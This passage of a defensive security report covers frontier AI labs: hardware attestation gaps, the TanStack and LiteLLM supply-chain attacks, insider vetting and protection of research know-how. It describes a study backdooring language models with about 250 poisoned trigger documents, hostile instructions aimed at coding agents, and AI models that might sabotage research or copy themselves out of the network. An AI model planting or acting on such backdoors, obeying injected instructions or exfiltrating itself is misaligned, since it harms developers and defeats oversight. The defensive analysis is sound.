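Protection against sophisticated physical attacks is another gap. Nertney and Mandakolathur exclude only these from the threats NVIDIA defends against. They include "basic physical attacks", such as inserting a device into a connection to read passing data. The SL5 draft's finding that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks is therefore slightly too broad.

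The difference may be small in practice. SecurityWeek reports that academic researchers with physical access to servers extracted keys from Intel's and AMD's confidential computing systems, and that such keys can also undermine NVIDIA's. Intel (2025) replied that its product is still not meant to stop physical attacks of this type. NVIDIA's promised protection against basic physical attacks therefore depends on the security of the processor next to its accelerator.

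Inside an SL5 building, escorts and the two-person rule would make such an attack much harder, but they would not help if an attacker bought a similar server and extracted a key from it elsewhere. With that key, the attacker could make an unprotected machine look like a protected one. A developer can reduce this risk by accepting attestation only from chips it has bought and installed.

NVIDIA has also given up some security for speed. It removed encryption from the links between Hopper accelerators in one eight-accelerator mode "to improve performance". It restored the encryption in Blackwell, but the mode that Nertney and Mandakolathur describe covers at most eight accelerators, while a frontier training run uses thousands.

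Some attacks leave the firmware unchanged, so attestation can't detect them. Guo and Tomlinson cite research on Rowhammer, an attack that repeatedly accesses some memory cells to flip bits in neighboring ones. On an accelerator, this can make a model much less accurate even though every signature is still valid.

Outsiders have trouble finding such weaknesses. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study of NVIDIA's system, describes the system as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. The researchers had to work out how it operates before testing it, and they then reported their findings to NVIDIA. State agencies with more time and money can do the same work and keep the results secret.

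### Whether newer chips help

NVIDIA began shipping its next generation, Vera Rubin, in 2026. The new Vera processor supports confidential computing, so a rack no longer needs an Intel or AMD processor for that purpose. NVIDIA says a single protected domain covers all the processors, accelerators and links in a 72-accelerator rack. The system can also check attestation offline, as an air-gapped SL5 network would require.

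| SL5 requirement | Hopper | Blackwell | Vera Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation that doesn't depend on the host processor | No | No | Apparently not, since the processor is inside the protected domain |
| Encrypted links between accelerators | Not in the eight-accelerator mode | Yes, for up to eight | Yes, across a 72-accelerator rack |
| Protection against physical attack | Basic attacks only | Basic attacks only | No specific claim in NVIDIA's description |

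Vera Rubin improves link security but does not settle either of the draft's main objections. Because NVIDIA makes both chips, the chain has one fewer outside supplier, but the developer depends more on NVIDIA. Attesting a whole rack is also new. The program of the CC Summit (2026), a confidential computing conference, includes an NVIDIA talk on the difficulty of treating dozens of accelerators, processors and switches as one trusted system. Operators constantly replace failed parts, and each replacement has to pass the checks before the whole rack is trusted again.

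Thiergart and colleagues name two alternatives. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, removes the host processor from the trusted area. The accelerator controls access to its own memory, and its firmware checks that tasks run in an approved order. The design is named after Huawei's Ascend chips. An American developer is unlikely to buy those, so NVIDIA or another chipmaker would have to adopt the idea.

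The other option is to run only fused kernels, which combine many small operations into one large program for the accelerator. The developer verifies that these programs can't leak data, alone or in combination. This approach needs no help from the chip maker, but researchers would have to repeat the verification whenever they changed a program. The approach is more practical for running a finished model than for experimental training.

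A chip maker has to build security features into the design before tapeout, when the design goes to the factory. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want developers to state their requirements while the maker is still planning the chip. They list as an open question whether suitable accelerators will exist in time. To meet a target of 2028 or 2029, developers that want such chips need to ask for them now.

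### The Weight Custody Manifest

While chip makers work on better isolation, the confidential computing company OPAQUE has tried to standardize the release of decryption keys. In September 2026 it published the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for developers whose models run on other people's machines. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, gives the example of a customer that insists on keeping a frontier model within its own country. Once the weights leave the developer's data center, a contract that forbids copying can't prevent it.

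Under the manifest, the weights travel encrypted, and the developer signs a list of conditions that the receiving system must meet. A key broker then carries out the attestation exchange by sending a single-use challenge and tying the answer to the chip, the program running on it and that particular launch. The broker also checks for revoked certificates. If the system fails any condition, the broker withholds the key. The developer can withdraw access later, but this can't recover weights already extracted.

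OPAQUE's public tests and demonstration provide little evidence that the system works on real hardware. All 91 public tests can pass without any special chip, because they use synthetic attestation evidence and skip the cryptographic check of the accelerator. The demonstration runs the broker and the protected program together in one ordinary process, with a placeholder key. The tests can help find errors in the protocol's logic, but an assessor couldn't use them to approve a data center.

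The company says it also ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on separate AMD and Intel servers. That is better evidence, though it is self-reported and the test was far smaller than a cluster of thousands of accelerators. Pogorelec also points out that a valid signature looks the same whether it comes from the real chip or from a thief who has extracted its key. The manifest could give a future standard a common format for conditions and keys, but it can't be more secure than the chips it runs on.

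### What developers can require from suppliers

Attestation can't detect a backdoor built into the root of trust itself, so a developer has to examine who made the hardware and how. Thiergart and colleagues rely mainly on SP 800-161, NIST's guidance on supply chain risk, and add little of their own except on accelerators.

| Control | What the developer does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier inventory (SR-13) | Lists its direct suppliers, what they provide and how critical it is | Leaves out the suppliers' own suppliers |
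| Supplier reviews (SR-6) | Judges all suppliers continuously by the same criteria | Suppliers may refuse to share enough information |
| Component authenticity (SR-11) | Buys from lists of approved bidders and manufacturers, and reports counterfeits | Few alternatives if a major maker fails |
| Inspection (SR-10) | Uses X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests before first use and periodically afterward | Too slow for every chip |
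| Acceptance tests (SR-5(2)) | Checks on a sample of accelerators that memory isolation, attestation and firmware checks work | A hidden circuit may pass |
| Duties for subcontractors (SR-3(3)) | Makes its main contractors pass the same requirements down the chain | Each company has to enforce them on the next |

For the last control, the draft also asks for checks on "fourth- and fifth-party suppliers", meaning a direct supplier's own suppliers and the companies that supply them. These checks matter because a developer may know who assembled its servers but not who made the power regulators on the boards. The draft requires vetting of outside engineers who work on critical parts, using the same five tiers that apply to the developer's own staff.

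Sampling works well against ordinary counterfeits but badly against a targeted attack. If 1 percent of a shipment is fake, inspecting 300 randomly chosen chips gives about a 95 percent chance of including at least one fake. If a spy has altered only 10 of 64,000 chips, inspecting 640 random chips gives about a 10 percent chance of including an altered one, and the inspector still has to recognize the change. Inspection is therefore most useful for parts that control many others, such as BMCs and the network encryptors. The developer should also keep suppliers from learning which shipment is going to which site.

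Buying from several makers limits the damage any one of them can cause, and the draft calls for this where the market permits. But software written for one type of accelerator needs a lot of work to run well on another. A developer that can't trust or replace a part can design its own, as Google does with its accelerators. The draft also mentions the US government's Trusted Foundry program, but private companies can use it only for government contracts.

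### Why buyers need to ask together

Making a chip more secure at a developer's request would cost the maker money and might delay a product that already sells well. If the developer refuses to buy chips until the security improves, a competitor can buy them and train its model sooner. Often the developer isn't the buyer. At the Abilene data center, for example, OpenAI would have to persuade Oracle, which owns the chips, to ask NVIDIA for the change.

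*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo's proposal for the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, gives two reasons why companies acting alone spend too little on security. First, most of the harm from a compromised AI system falls on others. For example, a backdoor that a foreign state plants for use in wartime does the company no harm in peacetime. Second, a company that spends heavily on security falls behind competitors that don't.

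A shared standard could reduce the cost of tamper-resistant hardware and the competitive disadvantage of waiting for it. Suppose a tamper-resistant design costs $200 million to develop. Spread over one order of 64,000 accelerators, this adds about $3,100 to each, but spread over 5 million it adds $40. If all the large buyers ask for the same design, the maker has only one to develop, and no developer falls behind its competitors by waiting for it.

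Customer demand has already influenced these chips. Nertney and Mandakolathur attribute NVIDIA's move into confidential computing to privacy laws, companies' need to share sensitive data, and governments' interest in running their own AI. Customers with these concerns mostly want to keep their data from other tenants and the cloud operator. Few expect a foreign agent to open the server, which may be why NVIDIA left sophisticated physical attacks out of scope. Frontier developers would have to demand protection against those attacks themselves.

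Government purchasing could also encourage suppliers to follow voluntary standards. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, an analysis from the law firm Wiley, notes that some federal purchases already require SP 800-161. A server maker that changes its products to win those contracts may sell the same version to all its customers.

A standard gives buyers leverage only if enough of them would refuse hardware that fails it. When chips are scarce, buyers may accept exceptions instead. Suppliers may also press for a standard that their current products already meet. Chip providers have an opportunity to do so as advisers to the SL5 Task Force, though their advice also helps keep its requirements realistic. Encouragingly, the draft requires isolation from the host, which NVIDIA's current products don't appear to provide.

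### Proposals for government help

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) doubts that companies will pay for all the necessary research. It wants DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to create two program manager posts, one for the security of AI hardware and one for its physical supply chain. The managers' priorities would include chips that leak less information through power use and radio signals. IAPS also proposes grants and prizes to fund the work.

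Nevo proposes government testbeds where specialists would try to break into AI hardware. If chip makers supplied their designs, this would address the secrecy that hampers outside researchers. Nevo also wants agencies to license anti-tamper technology that the US government has so far kept to itself. That could save chip makers years of work, but each company that receives the technology gives foreign states another place to steal it from.

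IAPS recommends that the US Commerce Department identify which data center components come from China and then help move their production to more trusted countries. It suggests discouraging data centers from buying the Chinese parts through rules on foreign technology and conditions on export licenses for American chips. The 2025 US AI Action Plan also aims to keep adversary-made equipment out of AI infrastructure. Nevo suggests tracking components from factory to data center, including their shipping routes, and considering a reserve of critical parts.

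Mapping the supply chain is worthwhile even if moving production proves too expensive, because no developer can see the whole chain from its own contracts. Moving production out of China would reduce the risks that China tampers with parts or stops selling them. But IAPS warns that attackers may also compromise products made elsewhere, so a developer would still have to inspect a cooling pump from a friendly country.

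## Protecting software and training data

A developer may order chips only a few times a year, but it takes in outside code and data every day. One command can install a software library and dozens of packages it depends on, most of them written by people the developer has never dealt with.

### How outside code and data get in

Much of the code AI developers use comes from open-source libraries. Guo and Tomlinson give an early example of an attack through such code. In December 2022, attackers targeted PyTorch, a widely used framework for training AI models, through a malicious dependency called torchtriton. Anyone who installed the affected version of PyTorch also installed the attackers' package.

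Developers also download models that others have trained, for instance to sort or label data. Files in some model formats can run code when opened, so a model can carry ordinary malware as well as hidden behavior. Guo and Tomlinson note that incidents involving malicious models on sites such as Hugging Face have increased significantly.

Training data comes from the public web, where anyone can publish, and from vendors who pay people to write or grade examples. A finished model may take in more outside text when it looks up documents to answer a question.

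Coding agents, which are AI models that write and run programs, bring in outside code and data. An agent may choose and install a package before anyone has looked at it, and the web pages it reads may contain hostile instructions.

### How a web library reached OpenAI

TanStack is a family of open-source JavaScript libraries for building web applications. In May 2026, an attacker used its automated release system to distribute malware. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) and SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) describe the steps. (SLSA is a framework for securing the way software is built.)

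1. The attacker copied a TanStack code repository and proposed a harmless-looking change. An unsafe setting let the attacker's code run with the main project's permissions.
2. That code planted malicious files in a cache, a store of reusable files that the release system also used.
3. The next day, maintainers approved unrelated changes and the release system loaded the poisoned cache. The malicious code then read a temporary publishing credential from the machine's memory.
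4. Within six minutes it had published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript code.

The malware ran automatically on installation. It collected credentials for cloud accounts, code repositories and other systems, then tried to infect any packages the victim maintained. SLSA reports that it spread to more than 170 packages, including some belonging to the AI developer Mistral.

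It also infected two OpenAI employees' devices. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), the malware reached some of the internal code repositories those employees could open and took a limited number of credentials. The repositories also held the certificates that prove an app comes from OpenAI. The company replaced them as a precaution, and Mac users had to update their apps by June 12. OpenAI found no evidence that the attackers had reached customer data, production systems or intellectual property. This is the company's own account, though it hired an outside forensics firm to help investigate.

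Outsiders found the malicious packages within about 20 minutes. The security company StepSecurity, which scans new releases on the major registries, says one package set off several of its detectors within minutes. TanStack learned of the attack from outside researchers and acknowledged that it might have gone unnoticed for much longer if the malware hadn't accidentally broken some tests. OpenAI did not explain how it discovered the infection on its devices.

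Package managers, the programs that install libraries, can refuse any version younger than a chosen age. This simple control would have protected OpenAI, and a one-day wait would have been ample because outsiders caught these packages so quickly. OpenAI had begun introducing the setting after an earlier incident involving another JavaScript library, Axios, but the two infected devices did not have it yet. A standard should therefore require evidence that a control is working on every device, because a written policy would not have revealed that these two lacked it.

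### The same tool, twice in one year

Twice in 2026, attackers spread malware through LiteLLM, an open-source tool that connects programs to AI models. The first attack reached Mercor, a company that supplies training data. Nolan (2026) lists OpenAI and Anthropic among its customers in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*. The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM* reports that the hacking group Lapsus$ said it had hundreds of gigabytes of Mercor's data, a claim Mercor had not confirmed. Stolen training data could show a rival what a developer is teaching its models, and an intruder who could also change the data might alter what the models learn.

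The second attack began in May, when LiteLLM accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. It removed the file but did not cancel the key. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that an attacker used the key in October to take control of all of LiteLLM's code repositories. The malicious version was downloaded about 49,000 times in the roughly two hours it was available. Within four and a half hours of uploading it, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to.

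A one-day wait would have protected LiteLLM's users in October too. It would not help against malware that stays hidden for months, and it also delays urgent security fixes. Guo and Tomlinson report that attackers now exploit newly disclosed flaws much sooner than they did in 2018, so developers need a quick way to approve exceptions for these fixes.

### How few documents can poison a model

Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that a model learns something the attacker wants. The attacker may want to make the model worse or to plant a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger.

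*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' common assumption that an attacker must control a certain share of the training data, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison. The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, the largest on 260 billion tokens of text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data, each containing a trigger phrase followed by random tokens. They counted an attack as successful if the model produced gibberish after the trigger and behaved normally otherwise.

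One hundred poisoned documents did not work reliably, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up about 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training text.

Gibberish is a simple behavior to teach, and a backdoor that makes a model write subtly faulty code might need more documents. The experiment also did not cover models as large as today's frontier systems, and an attacker would still have to get the documents into the developer's data and past its filters. Still, the result is strong evidence against relying on the size of a dataset for protection.

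It also shows why spot checks are inadequate. If documents average 1,000 tokens, 260 billion tokens is 260 million documents, of which about one in a million is poisoned. Someone who read 10,000 randomly chosen documents would have about a 1 percent chance of seeing a poisoned one.

### The SL5 draft's checks on incoming data

Thiergart and colleagues treat outside data much like a delivery of hardware, since either can contain an attack planted by a supplier. Their draft sets out a procedure for everything that enters the SL5 network:

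1. **Staging.** All outside data arrives in an area physically separated from internal systems.
2. **Automated screening.** Detectors look for poisoned examples, attempts to override a model's safety rules, and inputs designed to make a model fail. They must check text, images, audio, video, code and configuration files, whatever the intended use.
3. **Quarantine.** Anything that looks malicious or ambiguous, or that the detectors can't process, stays in isolation.
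4. **Human review.** People examine quarantined data before the developer clears or rejects it. The developer may have them review all of it or only a sample large enough to test the detectors.
5. **Transfer.** Data that has passed moves to the internal systems.

The draft lets developers set the detectors' thresholds but calls for stricter thresholds on riskier material, such as training data and the code that runs the infrastructure.

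The paper acknowledges that the second step may fail. It calls reliable detection of hostile content an open research problem and describes the best available defenses as "insufficient against sophisticated adversaries". It requires developers to invest in better detection, but says it is uncertain whether the necessary breakthroughs will come. A detector may itself be an AI model, so an attacker can write a document designed to fool it.

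Human review would protect training data less than the draft's overview suggests. In the overview, outside data must wait for both automated detection and human review, but the detailed control requires people to review only what the detectors have flagged or could not judge. A poisoned document that the detectors missed would therefore get through without human review. The next version should state which rule applies, though reviewing everything would be impractical. Even if detectors wrongly flagged only one harmless document in a thousand, a set of 260 million would produce 260,000 false alarms. A reviewer reading 200 a day would need more than five years of working days to get through them.

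The procedure is still worth having because it gives the developer one place to apply every check, with no route around it. Ordinary malware scanners work well there against known threats, and outsiders have time to expose a bad package while it waits. Even if the TanStack malware had got through, it would have had no internet connection to send stolen credentials.

Imperfect detectors also make an attack more visible. If they catch 90 percent of poisoned documents, an attacker who needs 250 to get through must plant about 2,500. Planting that many may not cost much more, but about 2,250 similar documents would end up in quarantine, where reviewers would have a good chance of noticing the pattern. Under the draft, developers would keep samples of what they catch and record which version of the detector screened which data, so they can rescan old data when detection improves.

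A later scan may find poisoned documents that the model has already trained on. If the developer knows when those documents entered training, it could return to a checkpoint from before then. Guo and Tomlinson recommend keeping records that trace data from its arrival to its effect on the weights, but acknowledge that doing so without slowing training is a major engineering challenge.

The procedure covers only data from outside. Developers also train models on text written by other models, and a compromised model inside the network could poison that text, which would not pass through staging. Thiergart and colleagues plan to address compromised models more directly in later versions.

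### What signatures, component lists and pinned versions prove

Software companies already have tools for checking where code came from. The malicious TanStack packages carried valid signatures, so they are a useful test of what each tool can do.

| Tool | What it proves | What it doesn't prove | Effect on the TanStack attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed build record | Which system built the package, and from which repository | That nobody interfered with the build | None, because the record was genuine |
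| Isolated build system | That other builds could not interfere or reach the signing credentials | That the source code is harmless | Would have blocked the poisoned cache |
| Component list | Which packages and versions a program contains, if the list is accurate | That any of them is safe | Would have helped victims find affected programs afterward |
| Pinned version | That the file is the same one the developer chose earlier | That the earlier choice was safe | Would have kept the older version until someone updated it |
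| Independent rebuild | That the published file matches its source code | That the source code is harmless | Would have produced a different file, if the build was repeatable |

According to some reports, the packages had met SLSA's Build Level 3. The SLSA project disputes this because Level 3 requires isolation between builds, which TanStack's system lacked. npm's built-in records reach only Level 2. That level stops an impostor from claiming to be TanStack, but it doesn't stop someone who has taken over TanStack's own release system. The SLSA project has an interest in defending its framework, but its explanation fits the details of the attack. The project also concedes that its build levels don't cover the unsafe setting that let the attacker in.

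Buyers therefore need to know more than whether a package is signed. A standard should require suppliers to state which level their build system meets and who checked it. It should also require monitoring. Both TanStack release runs that published malware had ended in failure, and SLSA points out that an alert for packages published by failed runs would have exposed the attack within minutes.

The rule that only signed code may run next to the weights has a similar limit. If the developer's tests miss a malicious library, the developer will sign it along with everything else. The signing keys need protection too, and a source code repository is a poor place to keep them, as OpenAI's replacement of its certificates shows. The SL5 draft requires hardware-protected storage for the keys inside accelerators. Extending that rule to code-signing keys would prevent malware from copying them, although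 an intruder might still be able to use the hardware to sign unauthorized code.

### The cost to researchers

Component lists take the least of researchers' time because software can generate them automatically. Pinning is also easy at first, but someone has to review and test each update, and a team that falls behind keeps running code with known flaws. If packages must reach a minimum age before use, a researcher who wants a version released that morning has to wait until the next day or request an exception.

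Independent rebuilds need separate machines, and many programs don't produce an identical file each time they are built. SLSA says that comprehensive checking is expensive and that few organizations can do it for every package they use. It suggests that a trusted verifier check the evidence once and publish a signed summary. Frontier developers using the same libraries could then share the expense, but they would all depend on that verifier, which would become an attractive target for attackers.

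Thiergart and colleagues would have the developer write its own version of any component that is too risky to take from outside, and keep everything needed to maintain it. That is realistic for a small program that handles weights or keys, but not for a framework the size of PyTorch. The March text of the draft has no control on software component lists. Such lists are quicker to introduce than a building or a chip, so a later version could add them.

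Tools for models and data are less mature. OpenSSF's *Advancing Trust and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes Model Signing v1.0, a specification that lets developers sign a model and users verify the signature. A valid signature can show that nobody changed the file after signing, but a model that learned a backdoor in training would still pass verification.

SLSA compares a software component list to the ingredient label on food. An AI version would also have to cover models and training data, but the industry hasn't agreed on what to include. Nick Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology, who co-wrote a paper proposing minimum contents, said "we definitely don't agree what we need", according to the security company ReversingLabs. In the meantime, a developer can set its own minimum in contracts with data vendors. For example, it could require the source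 of each batch, a record of who worked on it, and a digital fingerprint that reveals later changes.

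## Protecting against insiders and the loss of research know-how

Checks on incoming code and data do little to protect against people the developer has already given access. An engineer who repairs a failing training run needs to see the training code, and a researcher looking for a better method needs to know what other teams have tried. Removing this access would prevent theft, but it would also stop much of the developer's own research.

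A useful idea can also leak without anyone taking a file. Experts told Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that an idea as compact as the attention mechanism behind the transformer, the design most language models use, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

Foreign governments can more easily pressure people who have family or business ties in their countries, and many AI researchers have such ties. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were born or educated abroad. That figure includes US citizens, but a developer that avoided hiring anyone born or educated abroad would, by this estimate, rule out most of the country's leading researchers.

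### The SL5 draft's five sensitivity levels

The SL5 draft gives every job a sensitivity level, from SenL-1 to SenL-5, based on its access to covered models and critical systems. These levels are separate from SL1 to SL5, which describe defenses. SenL-1 covers ordinary company access, and SenL-5 covers the custodians of the weights. A companion document defines the levels in between.

| Level | Vetting | Monitoring | What staff agree to |
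|---|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Disclosure form and baseline checks | Periodic criminal checks and account audits | Confidentiality and monitoring |
| SenL-2 | Disclosure form, deeper checks | Periodic criminal checks and account audits | Confidentiality and monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Disclosure form, deeper checks | More intensive | Reporting foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Adds interviews with the person and their references | More intensive | Two-person rules, giving notice of travel |
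| SenL-5 | Interviews, as at SenL-4 | Intensive monitoring of work on the most restricted systems | Special rules for custodians, restrictions after leaving |

Everyone fills in a "Private SF-86", modeled on the long questionnaire for US security clearances. The developer repeats the screening every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5, and also after a promotion or a warning sign. Over five years, that means three scheduled repeat checks at SenL-1 and four at SenL-5, a small difference for people with such different access. Most of the extra protection at SenL-5 therefore has to come from the interviews and the monitoring.

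The developer must also run an insider threat program that brings together its security, legal and personnel departments and can suspend someone's access. NIST's text for this control, which Thiergart and colleagues reproduce, cites evidence that some insider crimes follow visible trouble at work, such as lasting resentment or conflicts with colleagues. It also warns that using personnel records to spot such trouble raises privacy concerns.

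The draft requires a custodian's approval for operations on weights and forbids anyone to be alone in a red zone. SenL-5 staff may enter without an escort, but only in pairs. Everyone else, including SenL-4 staff and vendors, needs a SenL-5 escort the whole time, and the developer must log what they do.

This would be hard to apply in a research office. Even a desk with access to the SL5 network has to be in a red zone, so a SenL-4 researcher would need an escort to use it. If one escort could watch ten people, an office with 300 such researchers would need 30 custodians on duty as escorts. The developer could instead raise all 300 to SenL-5, but that would enlarge the group it most wants to keep small. A separate rule for offices where nobody can access the weights would avoid both problems.

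Thiergart and colleagues also count AI models as possible insiders, because a misaligned or compromised model might sabotage research or copy itself out of the network. Version 0.1 includes no measures specifically for this threat.

### What a private employer can't do

An applicant for a government clearance must need classified information for official duties and have a government agency as sponsor, according to RAND's account of federal vetting. A developer whose weights are not classified therefore can't simply ask for its staff to be cleared. Companies also lack some of the government's vetting powers. Government investigators can consult intelligence files that are closed to employers, and some agencies use polygraph tests, which the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 forbids most private employers to use for routine screening.

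State law adds less obvious obstacles. Most frontier developers are headquartered in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act applies if an employer pays an outside firm to investigate someone. The employer must describe the inquiry in writing, get written permission and let the person request a copy of the report. The investigation is still legal, but a planted agent could use these rights to learn what the company had found. Just Security reports that Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these requirements can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence.

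Thiergart and colleagues list two open problems as monitoring in California and Illinois and screening foreign citizens and staff in other countries to an equivalent standard. They call their scheme the strongest feasible private approximation of a clearance, but question whether any private scheme is enough for SL5. If none is, they suggest classified contracts, information sharing with the government, or new legal powers.

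A presidential memorandum in June 2026 directed the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies, which could include help with vetting staff. Just Security suggests that agencies keep sensitive findings to themselves and give the developer only a recommendation on access. It also suggests that Congress override state procedures such as California's for a few defined jobs.

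A developer could then act on a warning without reading the evidence. But a person wrongly refused access couldn't correct a mistake in a file they never saw, which is partly why California gives people the right to a copy. Allowing an appeal to someone independent who can read the file would partly address this objection.

Private vetting alone is probably not enough against the most capable states, but government vetting has also failed. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite Ana Montes, who spied out of political conviction, and Robert Hanssen, who spied for money. Both were Americans with security clearances. Government help would catch some people a company would miss, and two-person rules would limit the damage from anyone who passes both checks.

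### Foreign staff, privacy and recruitment

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign person access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide. It also shut out its own foreign employees, so staff access to the company's best models depended only on nationality until the department lifted the controls on June 30.

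The letter rests on a long-standing idea in US export rules, that showing controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to that person's country. Defense and chip companies manage this with a technology control plan, which sets out who may see what and under which conditions. Just Security recommends that AI developers do the same, but log prompts and answers as well as who opened which files, because an internal model can produce controlled information on demand, for instance during a test of its knowledge of biological weapons.

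Critics of vetting fear it will become discrimination against foreigners, especially Chinese researchers. To avoid this, Just Security proposes judging people by their contacts and conduct. US arms export rules already allow this in some cases, by screening for regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with their agents, or business ties there. Most employees would need only a check of their legal status and a search for their names on government watch lists. People who test unreleased models for dangerous abilities would also need a review of their foreign contacts, and the few who could move model weights would face the closest scrutiny.

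The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Federal Personnel Vetting Management Standards* (2024) require federal investigators to treat people with fairness and respect and forbid unlawful discrimination. A private standard could copy that rule and also have developers publish how often they refuse access to people of each nationality, so that outsiders could spot a pattern.

This reply works less well for Chinese citizens. The license exceptions that cover some technology for citizens of partner countries don't apply to them, so a developer must apply for a license for each person separately and keep them away from the controlled work while it waits. US policy is to refuse licenses for military technical data. Just Security accepts that developers may have to exclude some staff from work meant to draw weapons information out of a model, but not that they must exclude them from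 the models in general.

An overly broad exclusion would also help competitors. According to figures Just Security cites, 38 percent of researchers who published at leading AI conferences in 2024 earned their first degree in China, up from 29 percent five years earlier. China runs programs to recruit top researchers, and someone who expects to lose access to their work overnight has a reason to accept such an offer. Their departure could hurt a US developer more than a theft would, because the developer would also lose the researcher's future ideas.

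Intensive monitoring burdens citizens too, since it covers their travel, friendships and private messages. The best available response is to limit it to the few people with the most sensitive access, but that works only if the group stays small. The SL5 draft's escort rule would tend to enlarge the group.

### Why ideas are harder to contain than weights

A developer can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but know-how spreads through chat messages, slides and conversations. Capping outgoing data doesn't help much, because even at 1 megabit per second, a 3,000-character description of a training method would get through in 0.024 seconds. Two-person rules don't help much either, because both people can remember what they saw.

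Stolen methods can help a rival for longer than stolen weights, which are useful immediately but soon overtaken by newer models. Applying a method requires chips, data and engineers, but a rival that has them can use it in every later model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research showing that better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. By that measure, a secret method that halves the computing needed for training would give a rival about eight months of average progress.

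In their report, published on July 20, 2026, they try to work out what protecting such know-how would take. They consulted 20 experts around a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, ten in person and ten remotely, and interviewed eight experts individually. The experts judged, yes or no, whether each attack was feasible and whether defenses could stop it. The researchers turned the answers into five-point scores and looked for gaps between the strength of the attacks and that of the defenses. They used those gaps to adjust the security levels, then asked participants and people at the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, for corrections.

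Four of the experts worked in security engineering and four in security leadership, but only one had expertise in AI research and one in AI safety. The report is therefore stronger on how secrets leak than on how its rules would affect a laboratory. It refers readers to an appendix for the full scores, but the appendix contains no scores, so it is hard to tell how closely the experts agreed on each attack.

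The report lists 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories that RAND used for weights in 2024:

| Category | Vectors in 2024 | Vectors in 2026 | New for know-how |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | 4 | 3 | None |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | 3 | None |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | 2 | None |
| Bypassing the main defenses | 3 | 2 | None |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | 5 | Poisoning a model so that it later leaks secrets |
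| Human intelligence | 5 | 7 | Former employees, and drawing out secrets in conversation |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | 9 | Watching or listening from outside, and hidden devices inside |
| Physical access | 7 | 9 | Reading a screen over someone's shoulder |
| Supply chain | 3 | 4 | None |

Only six of the 44 are new, so the other changes in the counts seem to come from regrouping older attacks. The largest increase is in unusual access to data or networks, which includes most forms of eavesdropping. Eavesdropping is of little use for stealing a file of several terabytes, but overhearing a single meeting may be enough to steal an idea. In 2014, for example, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recovered speech from silent high-speed video of a vibrating bag of chips.

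The experts worried most about people. Someone at a conference can draw a secret out of a researcher with friendly technical questions, and a researcher used to open discussion may not notice. A former employee may not realize that something they know is a secret. The experts thought that even amateurs could exploit former staff, exposed passwords and badly configured systems. An AI coding assistant with access to all of a company's code may also show one team's secrets to another.

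### Five levels of protection for know-how

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, matched to the same five classes of attacker as the security levels for model weights. Each level includes the measures from all lower levels and those for protecting weights at the same level. A developer can still choose different targets for the two assets, such as level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its know-how.

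| Level | Main additions |
|---|---|
| ISL1 | Software that detects intruders on important devices and networks |
| ISL2 | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it, encrypted devices, exit procedures for departing staff, protection for whistleblowers |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments with named members, no personal devices, spot checks, software that flags unusual behavior |
| ISL4 | Separate encryption keys for each compartment, shielded and soundproofed rooms, two-person access to the most sensitive work, reporting of relationships, review of publications |
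| ISL5 | Government-cleared staff or an equivalent, no remote work, isolated buildings, separate suppliers for each compartment, possibly housing on site |

The report's main defense is to divide secrets into compartments, each open only to named people, so that a spy or a stolen password exposes one part of the company's knowledge instead of all of it. ISL4 also uses "canary traps", slightly different versions of a document for different readers, so that a leaked copy can be traced to its source.

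Many developers may already meet the first two levels, and defense contractors already work under rules like those of ISL3. The last two levels would change how a company operates and might need government help. The experts disagreed about whether that was worth it, although they largely accepted each other's facts about the threat and the burden of strict rules. Experts from intelligence work mostly considered shielding and soundproofing essential for protection against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted their value.

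### One training method at ISL3 and ISL5

The report follows a hypothetical case through every level. A team has found a training recipe that needs far less computing than its rivals' methods. Dr. Chen, who chooses training data on another team, needs to know how well the recipe works with different data. In a company that doesn't compartmentalize information, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and Chen downloads it to a laptop.

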